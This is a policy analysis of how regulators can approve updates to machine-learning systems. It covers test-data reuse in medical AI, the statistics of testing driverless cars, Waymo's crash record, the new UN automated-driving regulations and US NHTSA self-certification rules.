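Real test data are expensive, so developers reuse them. Testing twenty updates on 1,764 new bleeds each would take 35,280 bleeds, from about 350,000 patients. Reusing one test set avoids nearly all of that collection, but developers learn something about the set from each result, and later versions can come to fit its quirks. Sun and colleagues point out that, at the extreme, a version could pass by copying a good model's answers on every stored case while being wrong about everyone else.

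Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, measured the damage in a milder case. Four of the six authors worked at the FDA. The team started with the best possible model, so any change would make it worse, and had a simulated developer test 50 changes on the same 100 cases. The developer was told only whether each change passed or failed. When a change passed, the developer pushed the model further in the same direction. Each test had a 10% error rate.

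In 75% of 400 runs, this procedure approved at least one bad change. By the end, the tests indicated that the model's AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when it had actually fallen by 0.025. AUC is a common measure of accuracy that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking.

Hiding the scores is therefore not enough, since this developer learned a lot from the passes and fails alone. The error budget has to cover every version the developer might have submitted after each possible history of results. There is one possible first version, two possible second versions (one after a pass and one after a fail), then four, and so on. Fifteen updates give 32,767 possible versions, so dividing the budget equally leaves almost nothing for each.

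Feng and colleagues recover some of the loss by moving a version's share of the budget on to later tests when that version passes. They recover more by having the developer write down in advance how it expects to retrain the model, because versions that stay close to the plan resemble one another and need a smaller correction. In a second simulation, with 800 test cases and fifteen mostly good updates, equal division approved two updates on average and ended with a model whose AUC was 0.75, while the best method approved 5.5 and ended with an AUC of 0.80. The methods ranked in the same order on real intensive-care records, where the task was to predict dangerously low blood pressure half an hour ahead, though the gaps were smaller. A change control plan already describes how the manufacturer will retrain the model, so a manufacturer that has written one has done much of the work this method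 needs.

Ordinary practice is less strict. Many teams try several candidates on a validation set and adopt the best one if it beats the current model there. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) checked such decisions against data held out from the start. Across five collections of tasks, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates brought no improvement or made performance worse. Among updates accepted for gains of half a percentage point or less, the share was 38% to 64%.

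Sunaryono's remedy splits only the data the developer already has into three parts, chooses an update using two, judges it on the third, and rotates the parts. It then accepts the update only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds a set minimum. This cut the failures to 1.7% or less. On twelve clinical tasks they fell from 20% to none, although the tasks came from only six sources. The method guards against choosing and judging an update on the same data. It can't show whether the data resemble next year's patients, so a regulator should treat it as a minimum standard for the developer's own decisions and still want a separate test set for release.

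The safest arrangement is probably for an outside body to hold the test scans, return only a pass or a fail, and replace some of the scans regularly. Someone has to pay for that, and the developer doesn't learn why a version failed, which is often what it most needs to know.

### A floor for every group

An update can improve average performance while making performance worse on some types of cases. In the earlier example, version 2 found more bleeds overall but did worse on images from an old type of scanner. Requiring the version to meet the minimum performance level on each type of scanner separately would address this.

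The error budget doesn't need dividing among the tests here, because a version has to pass all of them. Zhang and colleagues explain that an unacceptable version is below the floor in at least one group. To reach patients, it must pass the test for that group, and the chance of that is still 2.5%. Extra tests would raise the risk of approving an unacceptable version if passing any one of them were enough.

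Requiring a version to pass a separate test for each type of scanner makes good versions more likely to be rejected. With four types of scanner and 1,764 bleeds from each, a version with a sensitivity of 0.90 on every type has an 80% chance of passing each test, but only about a 41% chance of passing all four (0.8⁴). Raising the chance of passing all four to 80% takes about 2,860 bleeds per scanner type, or 11,440 in total. When Zhang and colleagues tried their method on real images of handwritten digits, it rejected every update for lack of data, including one that raised average accuracy.

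A practical compromise is to set a lower floor for each group. A floor of 0.85 reduces the number of bleeds needed per scanner from 2,860 to about 460, if the regulator can accept that a version might miss 15% of bleeds on one scanner. Even 460 may be too many to collect for rare groups. The regulator then has to decide whether to keep the old version for those patients, although drift may be making that version worse too. The floors also protect only the groups that someone thought to list.

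### Harm too rare to count

Fatal crashes, unlike bleeds, are too rare per mile to collect, which makes a performance standard for driverless cars much harder to test. *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, calculates how far such cars would have to drive without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers.

Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the chance of a death in any one mile, *F*, was 0.0000000109. A car with that record gets through one mile without a death with probability 1 − *F*, and through *n* miles with probability (1 − *F*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that a car is better than this, the test must be long enough that a car at the human rate would survive it without a death only 5% of the time:

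(1 − *F*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

Showing that self-driving cars have a lower death rate than human drivers would take about 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Showing that the injury rate is lower would take fewer than four million miles without an injury, because people report about 70 times as many injuries as deaths.

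Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't prove safety by test-driving alone. Their calculation also assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes, as Lorenzo Strigini, a specialist in software reliability, noted in a 2025 mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. A fleet covering five million miles a week would need 55 weeks to reach 275 million miles, and few developers would leave their software unchanged for that long.

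### Do old miles count for new software?

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that tests support a claim about reliability only if they used the version of the software that the claim covers. It adds that for machine-learning components, data from earlier versions are probably unusable because nobody can explain how the models differ. If that is right, every retrained release needs a full new set of reliability tests.

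Other researchers would partly count the miles driven before an update. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) showed that strong evidence gathered before road testing can reduce the miles required. Its method assumes the worst about whatever the assessor doesn't know. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends this approach to a change of version. Version A's miles count in full for version B if the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, and count for less if the assessor is only fairly sure.

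Evidence gathered before a change can count for less afterwards. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a numerical example in which the car stays the same but the season changes. With 90% confidence that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure were worth about 120 summer ones. More winter driving helped less and less, because the remaining doubt was about how the two seasons compare.

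The paper leaves software updates to future work. Updates are harder to assess than changes of season. Weather records can support the claim that summer is safer than winter, but the claim that a retrained model is no worse than the last one needs evidence from tests, and that evidence is missing for fatal crashes. Partial credit for the previous version's safety record seems reasonable when an update is a small, well-understood fix. I would give very little credit to a newly trained driving model unless other tests show that it behaves much like the old one.

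#### What Waymo's record can support

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has by far the largest public record. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's figure. It also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death, than human drivers on similar streets. Waymo says it still has too few miles to publish a separate result for deaths. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper from an earlier round of this research, covered 56.7 million miles.

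The best outside check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (July 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and finds 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, than for human drivers. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the crash rate was 4% higher than for human drivers.

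Some critics object to the comparison with human drivers. People fail to report many crashes, while Waymo has to report even minor ones, so researchers must adjust the figures. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that never reach the police. Without that correction, its 82% reduction would be about 74%. The institute's staff had to judge from written reports which of 736 crashes an ordinary driver would have reported, and Streetsblog USA's *Report: Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that San Francisco's weaker result may reflect inconsistencies in this measure. These problems affect the estimated size of the benefit, but they are too small to account for the whole gap.

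The other objection, in Streetsblog's headline, is that the average human driver is too low a bar. That average includes people who are drunk, asleep or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and the average is a fair benchmark for that purpose. But a regulator has no reason to set the minimum for new releases at the human average. Once a fleet has shown that it can cut injuries by 80%, a release that cuts them by 40% is a serious decline in safety, even though it still beats human drivers.

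Other companies don't have to publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types across all companies that report, but this can't show how often a company's cars crash.

The main difficulty in judging a new release is that Waymo's results combine many versions of its software. Waymo says that separating the results by version would leave too few miles for firm conclusions. But combining them could hide a bad release almost completely. Suppose one version had twice the usual rate of injury crashes and drove 10 million miles before Waymo replaced it. It would cause about seven extra crashes, and the overall reduction would shrink by less than one percentage point. Even a test on those 10 million miles alone would detect the doubling only about two-thirds of the time.

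Waymo judges each release against the acceptance criteria in its safety case before deploying it, and later uses the crash record to check whether those judgements were sound. On that reading, the 271 million miles are evidence more about how the company approves software than about the version now on the road. A regulator can give them real weight as long as Waymo keeps approving releases in the same way, and should ask what has changed when it doesn't.

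## Approving self-driving systems on a safety case: the United Nations rules

Waymo writes its own safety case and decides whether a release meets it. In countries that use type approval, new United Nations rules will require a manufacturer to convince an authority first. The rules cover any automated driving system (ADS), meaning hardware and software that, while engaged, together perform the whole driving task within stated conditions.

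No practical set of tests can cover everything a car may meet on the road, although an authority would find fixed tests easier to judge than a safety argument. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, trace much of the uncertainty in approving self-driving cars to the open surroundings they drive in and the AI they use. It is hard even to list everything a car must notice. According to *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a page on the vehicle-regulation tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, the drafters considered a proposal in May 2026 to count animals as road users. Some asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects.

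### Numerical limits for a motorway lane

An earlier UN rule, Regulation No. 157, came much closer to a fixed test. It took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties. It covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself while the driver stays ready to take over. The original version allowed this only at speeds up to 60 km/h, and only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. A 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h and permitted lane changes.

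Regulation No. 157 puts numbers on particular dangers. Suppose a slower car cuts in ahead. The automated car must avoid a crash if the time to collision, as the other car enters the lane, is more than

*v* / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. A car braking at 6 m/s² closes the gap by *v*²/(2 × 6) metres before the speeds match, and dividing by *v* turns that distance into a time. The 0.35 seconds allows for a delay before the brakes act. If the automated car is doing 60 km/h and the other 24 km/h, *v* is 10 and the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. The rule applies only if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

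An authority can stage this on a track and repeat it after any update that might affect braking. Regulation No. 157 also requires an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, but its numerical requirements give the authority something definite to check. Such requirements are possible because a vehicle in a motorway lane meets few kinds of situation. On a city street, it may meet children between parked cars, cyclists avoiding potholes and police officers waving traffic through red lights, and nobody has a formula for each of these.

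### Two instruments under two treaties

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes international vehicle standards, adopted two closely parallel instruments for automated driving in general, Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. The forum needed one text for each of its main treaties because countries use different certification systems.

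| | GTR No. 26 | UN Regulation No. 185 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1998 Agreement | 1958 Agreement |
| Parties include | United States, Canada, China, European Union, Japan, United Kingdom | European Union, Japan, United Kingdom, Australia |
| Legal effect | Countries consider it for their own law | Authorities can grant approvals that other parties recognise |
| Status in early December 2026 | Established, but binding on manufacturers only where a country adopts it | Still a draft, and not in force |

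The GTR does not approve any vehicle. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the American road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each party should start its own process for adopting all or part of the text. A party that decides it can't do so must tell the forum why in writing. China is already working on a more detailed national rule based on the draft GTR, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

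Regulation No. 185 is the one that will lead to certificates. Under the 1958 Agreement, parties recognise each other's approvals (European Commission, 2025). Some parties, such as Australia, don't issue approvals. The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles.

Regulation No. 185 will count as adopted and enter into force around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gave them six months to do so. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had reported in June that the rules would enter into force in about a month. A party can also opt out of applying the regulation. Until it enters into force, a manufacturer that wants approval for a driverless vehicle has to use other law, such as the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation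 (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's own type-approval rule for fully automated vehicles.

### What the authority examines

In March 2026 a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that both texts depend more on the manufacturer's safety management system, safety case and reports from the road than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This makes them largely management-based, with a broad performance standard as well. Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American car industry's lobby group, quotes and criticises the draft GTR clause by clause in comments to NHTSA. Drafters edited the text again before the June vote, so the draft's clauses are a guide to the assessment but do not always match the final wording.

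#### Auditing the organisation

A safety management system is the organisation, procedures and records a firm uses to find and control safety risks. The authority, or a testing body it appoints, audits this system. The audit covers who makes safety decisions, how the firm identifies hazards and controls its suppliers, and whether these arrangements last for the life of the vehicle.

An auditor can easily end up checking paperwork, as American inspectors did in fish plants. According to GlobalAutoRegs, firms were expected under the earlier wording of the official guidance to actively develop and maintain their staff's competence, while a proposed revision focuses on whether training plans exist and are kept up. The same proposal replaces "effective communication channels" with "communication channels". A firm could satisfy the new wording with a training plan that taught its staff nothing.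 The changes do make an auditor's job more definite, which may be why they were proposed.

#### Building the safety case

The manufacturer also submits a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. For example, a company that wants to run driverless taxis at night might claim that they pose no unreasonable risk to people crossing unlit streets. In its argument, the company breaks this into narrower claims: that the sensors detect a person early enough, that the software predicts where the person will walk, and that the car can stop in time from the speeds it uses. Evidence for early detection might come from recorded night drives that the developers had not used for training, and evidence for stopping from braking tests on wet and dry roads.

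An assessor can challenge the evidence by asking, for example, whether most people in the recordings wore light clothing. The assessor can also challenge the argument, which doesn't cover someone who steps out from behind a van. Gaps in an argument are harder to spot than weak evidence, because the case can omit a danger even if every test in the file is sound. The University of York has published a method for autonomous systems in which engineers build the case alongside the product, using ready-made argument patterns. These patterns can remind engineers of hazards they might have forgotten, but not of hazards peculiar to their city.

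The draft GTR also requires an independent review of the safety case, but the Alliance complains that the draft doesn't specify whether the reviewer has to come from outside the company.

#### Testing in simulation, on a track and on the road

The evidence comes from three settings because each makes up for a weakness in the others. The taxi company can simulate a child running out from between parked cars ten thousand times, varying the speed, the light and the gap, but the results are only as accurate as the simulated sensors and brakes. On a track, the company can repeat a few dozen of these cases with a dummy and check whether the real car behaves as the simulated one did. Driving on public roads exposes the car to situations nobody thought to simulate, but dangerous events are too rare there for road driving to provide most of the evidence.

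The authority therefore has to judge the simulator as well as the car. The draft even covered the qualifications of individual people who work on the simulation, which the Alliance calls "extremely prescriptive". A late amendment described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) requires manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools. That seems more useful than a list of qualifications, since an assessor can compare the limits with the claims that rely on the tools.

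The draft lets each country decide whether its authority will also run its own confirmatory tests. A few surprise tests can show whether the manufacturer reported its results honestly and whether they can be repeated, though they can't establish that a car is safe. A company that doesn't know which scenarios the authority will choose also has less chance to prepare for them the way Volkswagen prepared for emissions tests.

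#### Monitoring and recording

After approval, the manufacturer has to monitor how the system performs and report to the authority. Connected Automated Driving describes two classes of event, critical and significant occurrences, and the draft also requires periodic reports. The authority can use the reports to check whether the safety case still holds. If the taxi company argued that its cars would rarely brake hard for no reason, a year of reports should be better evidence on that point than the original simulation.

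The reporting thresholds are disputed. Under the draft, an injury counts if it needs "medical attention", which the Alliance says could include buying a bandage at a pharmacy. The Alliance prefers the thresholds that American manufacturers already use. A broad threshold does produce trivial reports, but a narrow one would leave an authority waiting for serious crashes, which a small fleet may not have for years.

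Near misses offer a way around that problem. The European Commission has proposed using safety performance indicators, which include early warnings such as following too closely. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in a test on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, compared with 0.832 for time to collision. The data came from SHRP2, a large American study of human drivers, so an authority would still need to learn whether the same signs precede crashes by self-driving systems. An automated car might be safe following closely because it reacts faster than a person.

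Each vehicle must also carry a data storage system that records safety-relevant information about the automated driving. At a minimum, an investigator needs to know whether the system or a person was driving. Under the proposed guidance, the data should be retrievable through an interface that follows a public standard, so that authorities can read them without relying on the manufacturer.

### How safe is safe enough?

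The draft requires the system to perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The law firm Shoosmiths describes the adopted regulation in the same terms and adds that the system must not create unreasonable risk to the vehicle's occupants or other road users.

This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, and harder to measure because nobody keeps crash statistics for careful drivers alone. For motorway cut-ins, Regulation No. 157 avoids the problem by using a model driver who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. There is no such model for the whole of city driving. As the Alliance reminded NHTSA, the agency has acknowledged that the data, methods and metrics for performance standards of this kind "do not yet exist".

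The proposed guidance leaves it to the manufacturer to explain how it interprets the standard. A manufacturer could compare its car with data on a chosen group of human drivers. It could also specify what careful behaviour looks like in each situation and show that the car behaves that way, or use both methods. The guidance does not presume that any approach is better than another, so two manufacturers could meet the same standard with quite different levels of safety.

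Deciding what counts as an "unreasonable risk" requires a similar judgement. In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the engineering body SAE proposes that a fault should count as one only after an analysis of how often it occurs and how severe the result could be, within the conditions the manufacturer has declared. A taxi that stops needlessly once a week might be acceptable on a quiet street but perhaps not on a fast road. A taxi that fails to see a pedestrian once a year would almost certainly be unacceptable.

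Knowing the frequency and severity of harm isn't enough to judge whether a system is safe enough until somebody decides how much harm is too much. The EU's 2022 regulation went further and suggested an indicative criterion of one death per 10 million hours of operation, while letting manufacturers justify other measures. At 25 miles an hour, that is one death per 250 million miles, compared with about one per 92 million for American drivers in 2013. No company could drive enough before approval to demonstrate such a rate, but with a number, an assessor at least knows what the safety argument has to support.

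The draft GTR also contains absolute rules, such as the requirement that the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause collisions". The Alliance calls this unachievable because sensors can be blocked and other people behave unpredictably. The objection is reasonable if "cause" covers every crash in which the car was physically involved. If it covers only crashes for which the car's driving was to blame, the rule is closer to what people expect of a careful driver, and the dispute becomes one about how investigators assign blame.

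### One update, from the laboratory to the road

Suppose the taxi company gets approval under Regulation No. 185 once the regulation is in force. The company then finds through monitoring that its taxis brake late for people pushing bicycles across unlit roads. It retrains the model that detects pedestrians and wants to send the new version to every car.

The company first classifies the update. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, requires manufacturers to run a software update management system, which an authority audits and certifies for up to three years. For each update, the manufacturer must work out whether it affects any approved system or adds functions that weren't there at approval, identify which vehicles will receive it, check that it is compatible with them, and record all this. The manufacturer makes the decision, as it does under the FDA's flowchart, and the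 authority inspects the process behind it. This update clearly affects an approved system, because detecting pedestrians is central to what the authority approved. A change to the colour of the passenger screen probably wouldn't affect one.

In Regulation No. 156, the RXSWIN is the number that identifies the software relevant to a particular approval, and the X stands for the number of the regulation concerned. Under Regulation No. 157, the manufacturer must change the RXSWIN if an update leads to a new or extended approval. Two cars with the same RXSWIN can therefore run slightly different software if the differences were too minor to require a new or extended approval. An investigator who needs the exact version has to consult the manufacturer's records, which must link each RXSWIN to the software versions it covers.

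Countries have also had to deal with cars that are no longer in production, since taxis already on the road may receive software updates for another ten years. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a revised version of Regulation No. 156 requires the identification number for updates made after a vehicle is registered. Manufacturers can also seek separate approvals for software in registered and new vehicles, and avoid repeating tests where possible.

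The company then revises its safety case. The claim about detecting people at night needs new evidence, because the old results came from the old model. Other claims may need new evidence too. A model that detects pedestrians more readily may also detect some who aren't there, and a taxi that brakes for a shadow may be hit from behind. Engineers can't trace a requirement to particular weights in a neural network, but the structure of the safety case lets them list every claim that relies on the network and test each one again.

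That works less well for end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting the camera images to choosing how to drive. Almost every claim in the safety case then depends on the model that has changed. Japan raised related concerns in October 2026, including that investigators may struggle to reproduce such a system's behaviour or find the root cause of a crash. It has proposed a three-step review that could lead to special requirements for these systems.

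Finally, the company notifies the authority that granted the approval. Under the usual UN procedure, which Regulation No. 157 follows, if the change is unlikely to have an appreciable adverse effect, the authority can treat it as a revision and update the file. If the authority wants more inspections or tests, it extends the approval. It can also require a new approval. The retrained pedestrian model probably needs an extension, since an authority could hardly assume it has no adverse effects without looking at the tests.

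Once the authority agrees, the cars can install the update. If an over-the-air installation fails or stops halfway, Regulation No. 156 requires the car to return to its previous version or enter a safe state. This requirement doesn't cover an update that installs correctly but makes the car drive badly. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission has proposed an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Driverless fleets need one because every car can acquire the same fault in one night.

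#### Would an audited process be enough?

This procedure would be slow for a company that retrains its model every month. The Alliance warns that heavy documentation can freeze specifications and hold back improvements. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an alternative called an "AI management system", according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. Authorities would audit how a firm handles its data, trains and tests its models, controls changes and monitors the results, and would then not need to re-approve each model update.

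This resembles the FDA's change control plans, but it may drop their list of specific changes and thresholds. The regulator would instead rely mostly on the organisation's processes, and a firm with excellent processes can still produce a bad model. It would be safer to combine an audit of the process with an approval that sets a few limits every version has to meet, such as a minimum detection rate for pedestrians at night.

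### Do safety cases work?

The best reason to use a safety case is that it can cover designs the rule-writers did not foresee. HORIBA MIRA (2023), an engineering consultancy, recommended safety case reports over prescriptive approval for automated vehicles because the technology was changing fast and there was no standard way to assure its safety. A company that uses only cameras and one that uses lasers and detailed maps can each argue that its own design is safe. So can a company whose vehicle has no steering wheel, which would break many older rules. The forum had to amend about 90 existing regulations to cover vehicles with automated driving, including those without ordinary controls.

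Critics worry about confirmation bias. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. The clearest example is the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, even though modifications made during that time, including equipment for refuelling in flight, had added to the danger. A company whose earlier software has driven a hundred million miles safely could easily make the same assumption about its next release.

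Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and renaming them "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong. For an automated vehicle, the equivalent would be to pay an outside reviewer to look for flaws in the argument, and to require the company to list the evidence against it. AAMVA (2026), which represents American motor vehicle administrators, wants third-party review, published summaries and regular updates based on experience in use. The Alliance would let manufacturers use reviewers from a separate part of the same company. These reviewers would know the product better, but the Nimrod safety case also had an independent adviser, which didn't help.

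Assessors may also lack the ability to judge a safety case. The Alliance claims that no jurisdiction can assess one in the depth the draft expects. As a lobby, it has an interest in avoiding review before sale, but the claim is plausible because most of the people who understand these systems best work for the companies that build them. Britain has suggested approving an automated driving system as a separate unit, so that one assessment could serve several vehicle models, but it also noted drawbacks, including that a supplier might withhold information from the carmaker and that legal responsibility could become unclear. Even a very capable assessor would need gaps in Regulation No. 185 fixed. Another British paper identifies requirements in the regulation with no matching provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement.

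An authority in one country may also accept a weak argument that another would reject, yet the second country would normally have to recognise the approval. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether a clause on authorities' powers would apply to countries that receive an approval, and Britain answered that it covers only the authority that grants one. Carmakers may look for a lenient authority, as New Zealand's developers could when they needed a building approved. In response, the forum has set up a workshop on implementation so that authorities can compare their approaches. The workshop first met in October 2026, and the working party sent a guidance document to the forum's November session. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the drafters also expect at least two rounds of amendments. Shared guidance should narrow the differences, but a public record of what evidence each authority accepted would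 do more, because other countries could then see a weak approval before the cars arrived.

There is little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Britain has required them for offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and 167 people died. It also moved offshore safety to a different regulator and changed other rules at about the same time, so nobody can credit later improvements to safety cases alone. Nobody seems to have compared firms that must write safety cases with similar firms that don't have to, as Bennear did for factories required to plan. The new rules could make such a comparison possible if some countries adopt Regulation No. 185, others keep different systems, and all of them publish crashes and miles driven in the same form.

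## Manufacturer self-certification and recall: the United States vehicle rules

The United States voted for the new UN rules in June 2026 but has not adopted them as law. Manufacturers there still certify their own vehicles against standards that NHTSA writes.

### A certificate for the car but not for the driver

A federal vehicle standard must meet a need for safety, be practicable and use objective terms, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). The test procedure must also let a manufacturer verify that its vehicle complies. Self-certification requires objective tests because a company can't honestly declare that a car passes if the result depends on an official's opinion.

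Courts have enforced the requirement that safety standards be objective. In 1972, a federal appeals court sent an airbag rule back to NHTSA because the agency had not specified the crash-test dummy precisely enough for the test to give repeatable results.

A false declaration can stand for a long time. Zoox declared in July 2022 that its robotaxi, which has no steering wheel or pedals, met every federal standard. NHTSA investigated and reported several apparent violations in December 2024, according to Stocktwits' *US Regulator Grants Exemption For Zoox Vehicles To Be On Road* (2025).

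None of the standards covers driving itself. A vehicle with an automated driving system is legal if it meets the existing standards, which set no performance requirements for the system, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Sweeping Voluntary Program for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems*. The gap comes from an old division of labour in which NHTSA regulates the vehicle, while the states license drivers and enforce traffic law. This worked well enough when people did all the driving, but an automated driving system is part of the vehicle and also drives it.

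### The brake pedal

American vehicle standards are largely performance tests, but many are written for vehicles with a human driver. Standard No. 135, which has governed the brakes of cars and light trucks since 1995, requires a car travelling at 100 km/h to stop within 70 metres. It also contains the sentence "The service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control", which *OMB Approves NHTSA FMVSS 135 ADS NPMR* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) identifies as an obvious problem for a car with no driver.

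In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop the pedal requirement for vehicles that people can never drive. Vehicles that keep manual controls would still need the pedal, and every vehicle would still have to stop within the same distance. In Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison described the aim as keeping the performance requirements while removing "the design-restricting elements".

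The agency can't simply delete the sentence, because testers measure stopping distance from the point where the driver presses the pedal. For driverless vehicles, they would measure it from the point where the driving system sends the electronic command to brake, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The brake warning light, which now has to be in the driver's view, would have to be visible from every seat.

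The new starting point leaves out the time the software takes to notice a hazard. At 100 km/h, a car whose software takes an extra second to recognise a child in the road travels about 28 metres further before stopping, but its measured stopping distance doesn't change. The old test left out human reaction times too, but the states at least tested human drivers. NHTSA acknowledges the limit in *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, which describes the proposal as ensuring that vehicles can stop when commanded and leaves behaviour on the road to separate rules.

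NHTSA extended the comment period by 30 days, to late August. The existing standard applies until a final rule takes effect, so a company that wants to sell cars without pedals needs an exemption. Zoox received the first exemption for commercial robotaxis in July 2026, covering up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*.

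An exemption lets NHTSA oversee driving software in a way it otherwise cannot. The agency used to set an exemption's conditions once, for the life of the vehicle. It now issues an "operational authorization" based on what the system can do at the time, and can loosen or tighten the terms as the system changes. A robotaxi with a steering wheel and pedals needs no exemption, so it is not subject to this oversight even if its software is no better. NHTSA expects that exemptions may become unnecessary once it has updated its standards. Removing the pedal rule makes sense in itself, but it would also remove the agency's reason to supervise those vehicles' software in advance.

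### Why behaviour is harder to test than brakes

NHTSA could test whether a car stops for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, as American drivers must, by parking a bus on a track, driving the car towards it and measuring where the car stops. Waymo's robotaxis might well have passed this test in the autumn of 2025, when they were illegally driving past school buses in Texas. The fault made cars that had stopped, or were stopping, set off again because the software classified them as being in another vehicle's way. A test that ended when the car stopped, or that included no other traffic, could have missed it.

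The agency could add conditions such as traffic, a longer wait or rain, but five conditions with four settings each would give 1,024 combinations for a single skill.

Morrison wants a manufacturer that certifies its own vehicle to "know with certainty" whether the vehicle complies. That means publishing the tests, and developers can then train their software on the published cases. If NHTSA kept the cases secret, as an authority granting type approval can, manufacturers couldn't be certain of passing. The best compromise is probably to publish ranges of speeds and gaps instead of specific cases, and to require a car to pass at any point within them. NHTSA's 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking set ranges for speed. Ranges work less well for behaviour that depends on what several other road users are doing.

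Some duties are easy to measure. A House bill described by Holland & Knight (2026) would require a hotline for emergency crews that answers within 30 seconds, and would require automated vehicles to comply within two minutes when officials tell them to avoid an area. Anyone could check either by timing the response. Whether a car drove sensibly around a fire engine is harder to measure. That judgment is much closer to the UN's "competent and careful human driver", a phrase that would be hard to reconcile with the standard the court applied to the dummy.

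### Federal plans to December 2026

NHTSA announced on 10 March 2026 that it was starting work on performance requirements for automated driving systems. Morrison said the agency would first ask the public which "behavioral competencies" a vehicle should have and how to measure them. The Department of Transportation's national strategy, published on 3 September, confirms the plan but is not binding. Fischer (2026) reports in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* that NHTSA was then still developing an advance notice, the stage before a proposed rule.

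Morrison hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, which looks optimistic. In July NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather the data for the standards. Three years from then is mid-2029, so the agency will have to write the rule from partial results or miss the January target.

NHTSA could regulate companies' processes in the meantime, and has considered doing so. Its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) listed engineering measures and process measures, including UL 4600, an industry standard for safety cases. In January 2025 the agency proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme in which independent assessors would examine companies' safety work. It withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026 because it expected few companies to join. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation had warned that the burden of reporting would outweigh the benefits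 for most applicants, while the National Safety Council wanted the programme to be compulsory. Both criticisms had merit, because a company that can already operate without federal approval has little reason to volunteer for an inspection.

Congress could require safety cases. In June, Inside Global Tech (2026) noted numerous bills that could create a federal framework for automated vehicles. Any that haven't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. The important detail in a safety-case bill is whether NHTSA could reject a weak case. If it couldn't, a manufacturer might only have to declare that it had written a safety case.

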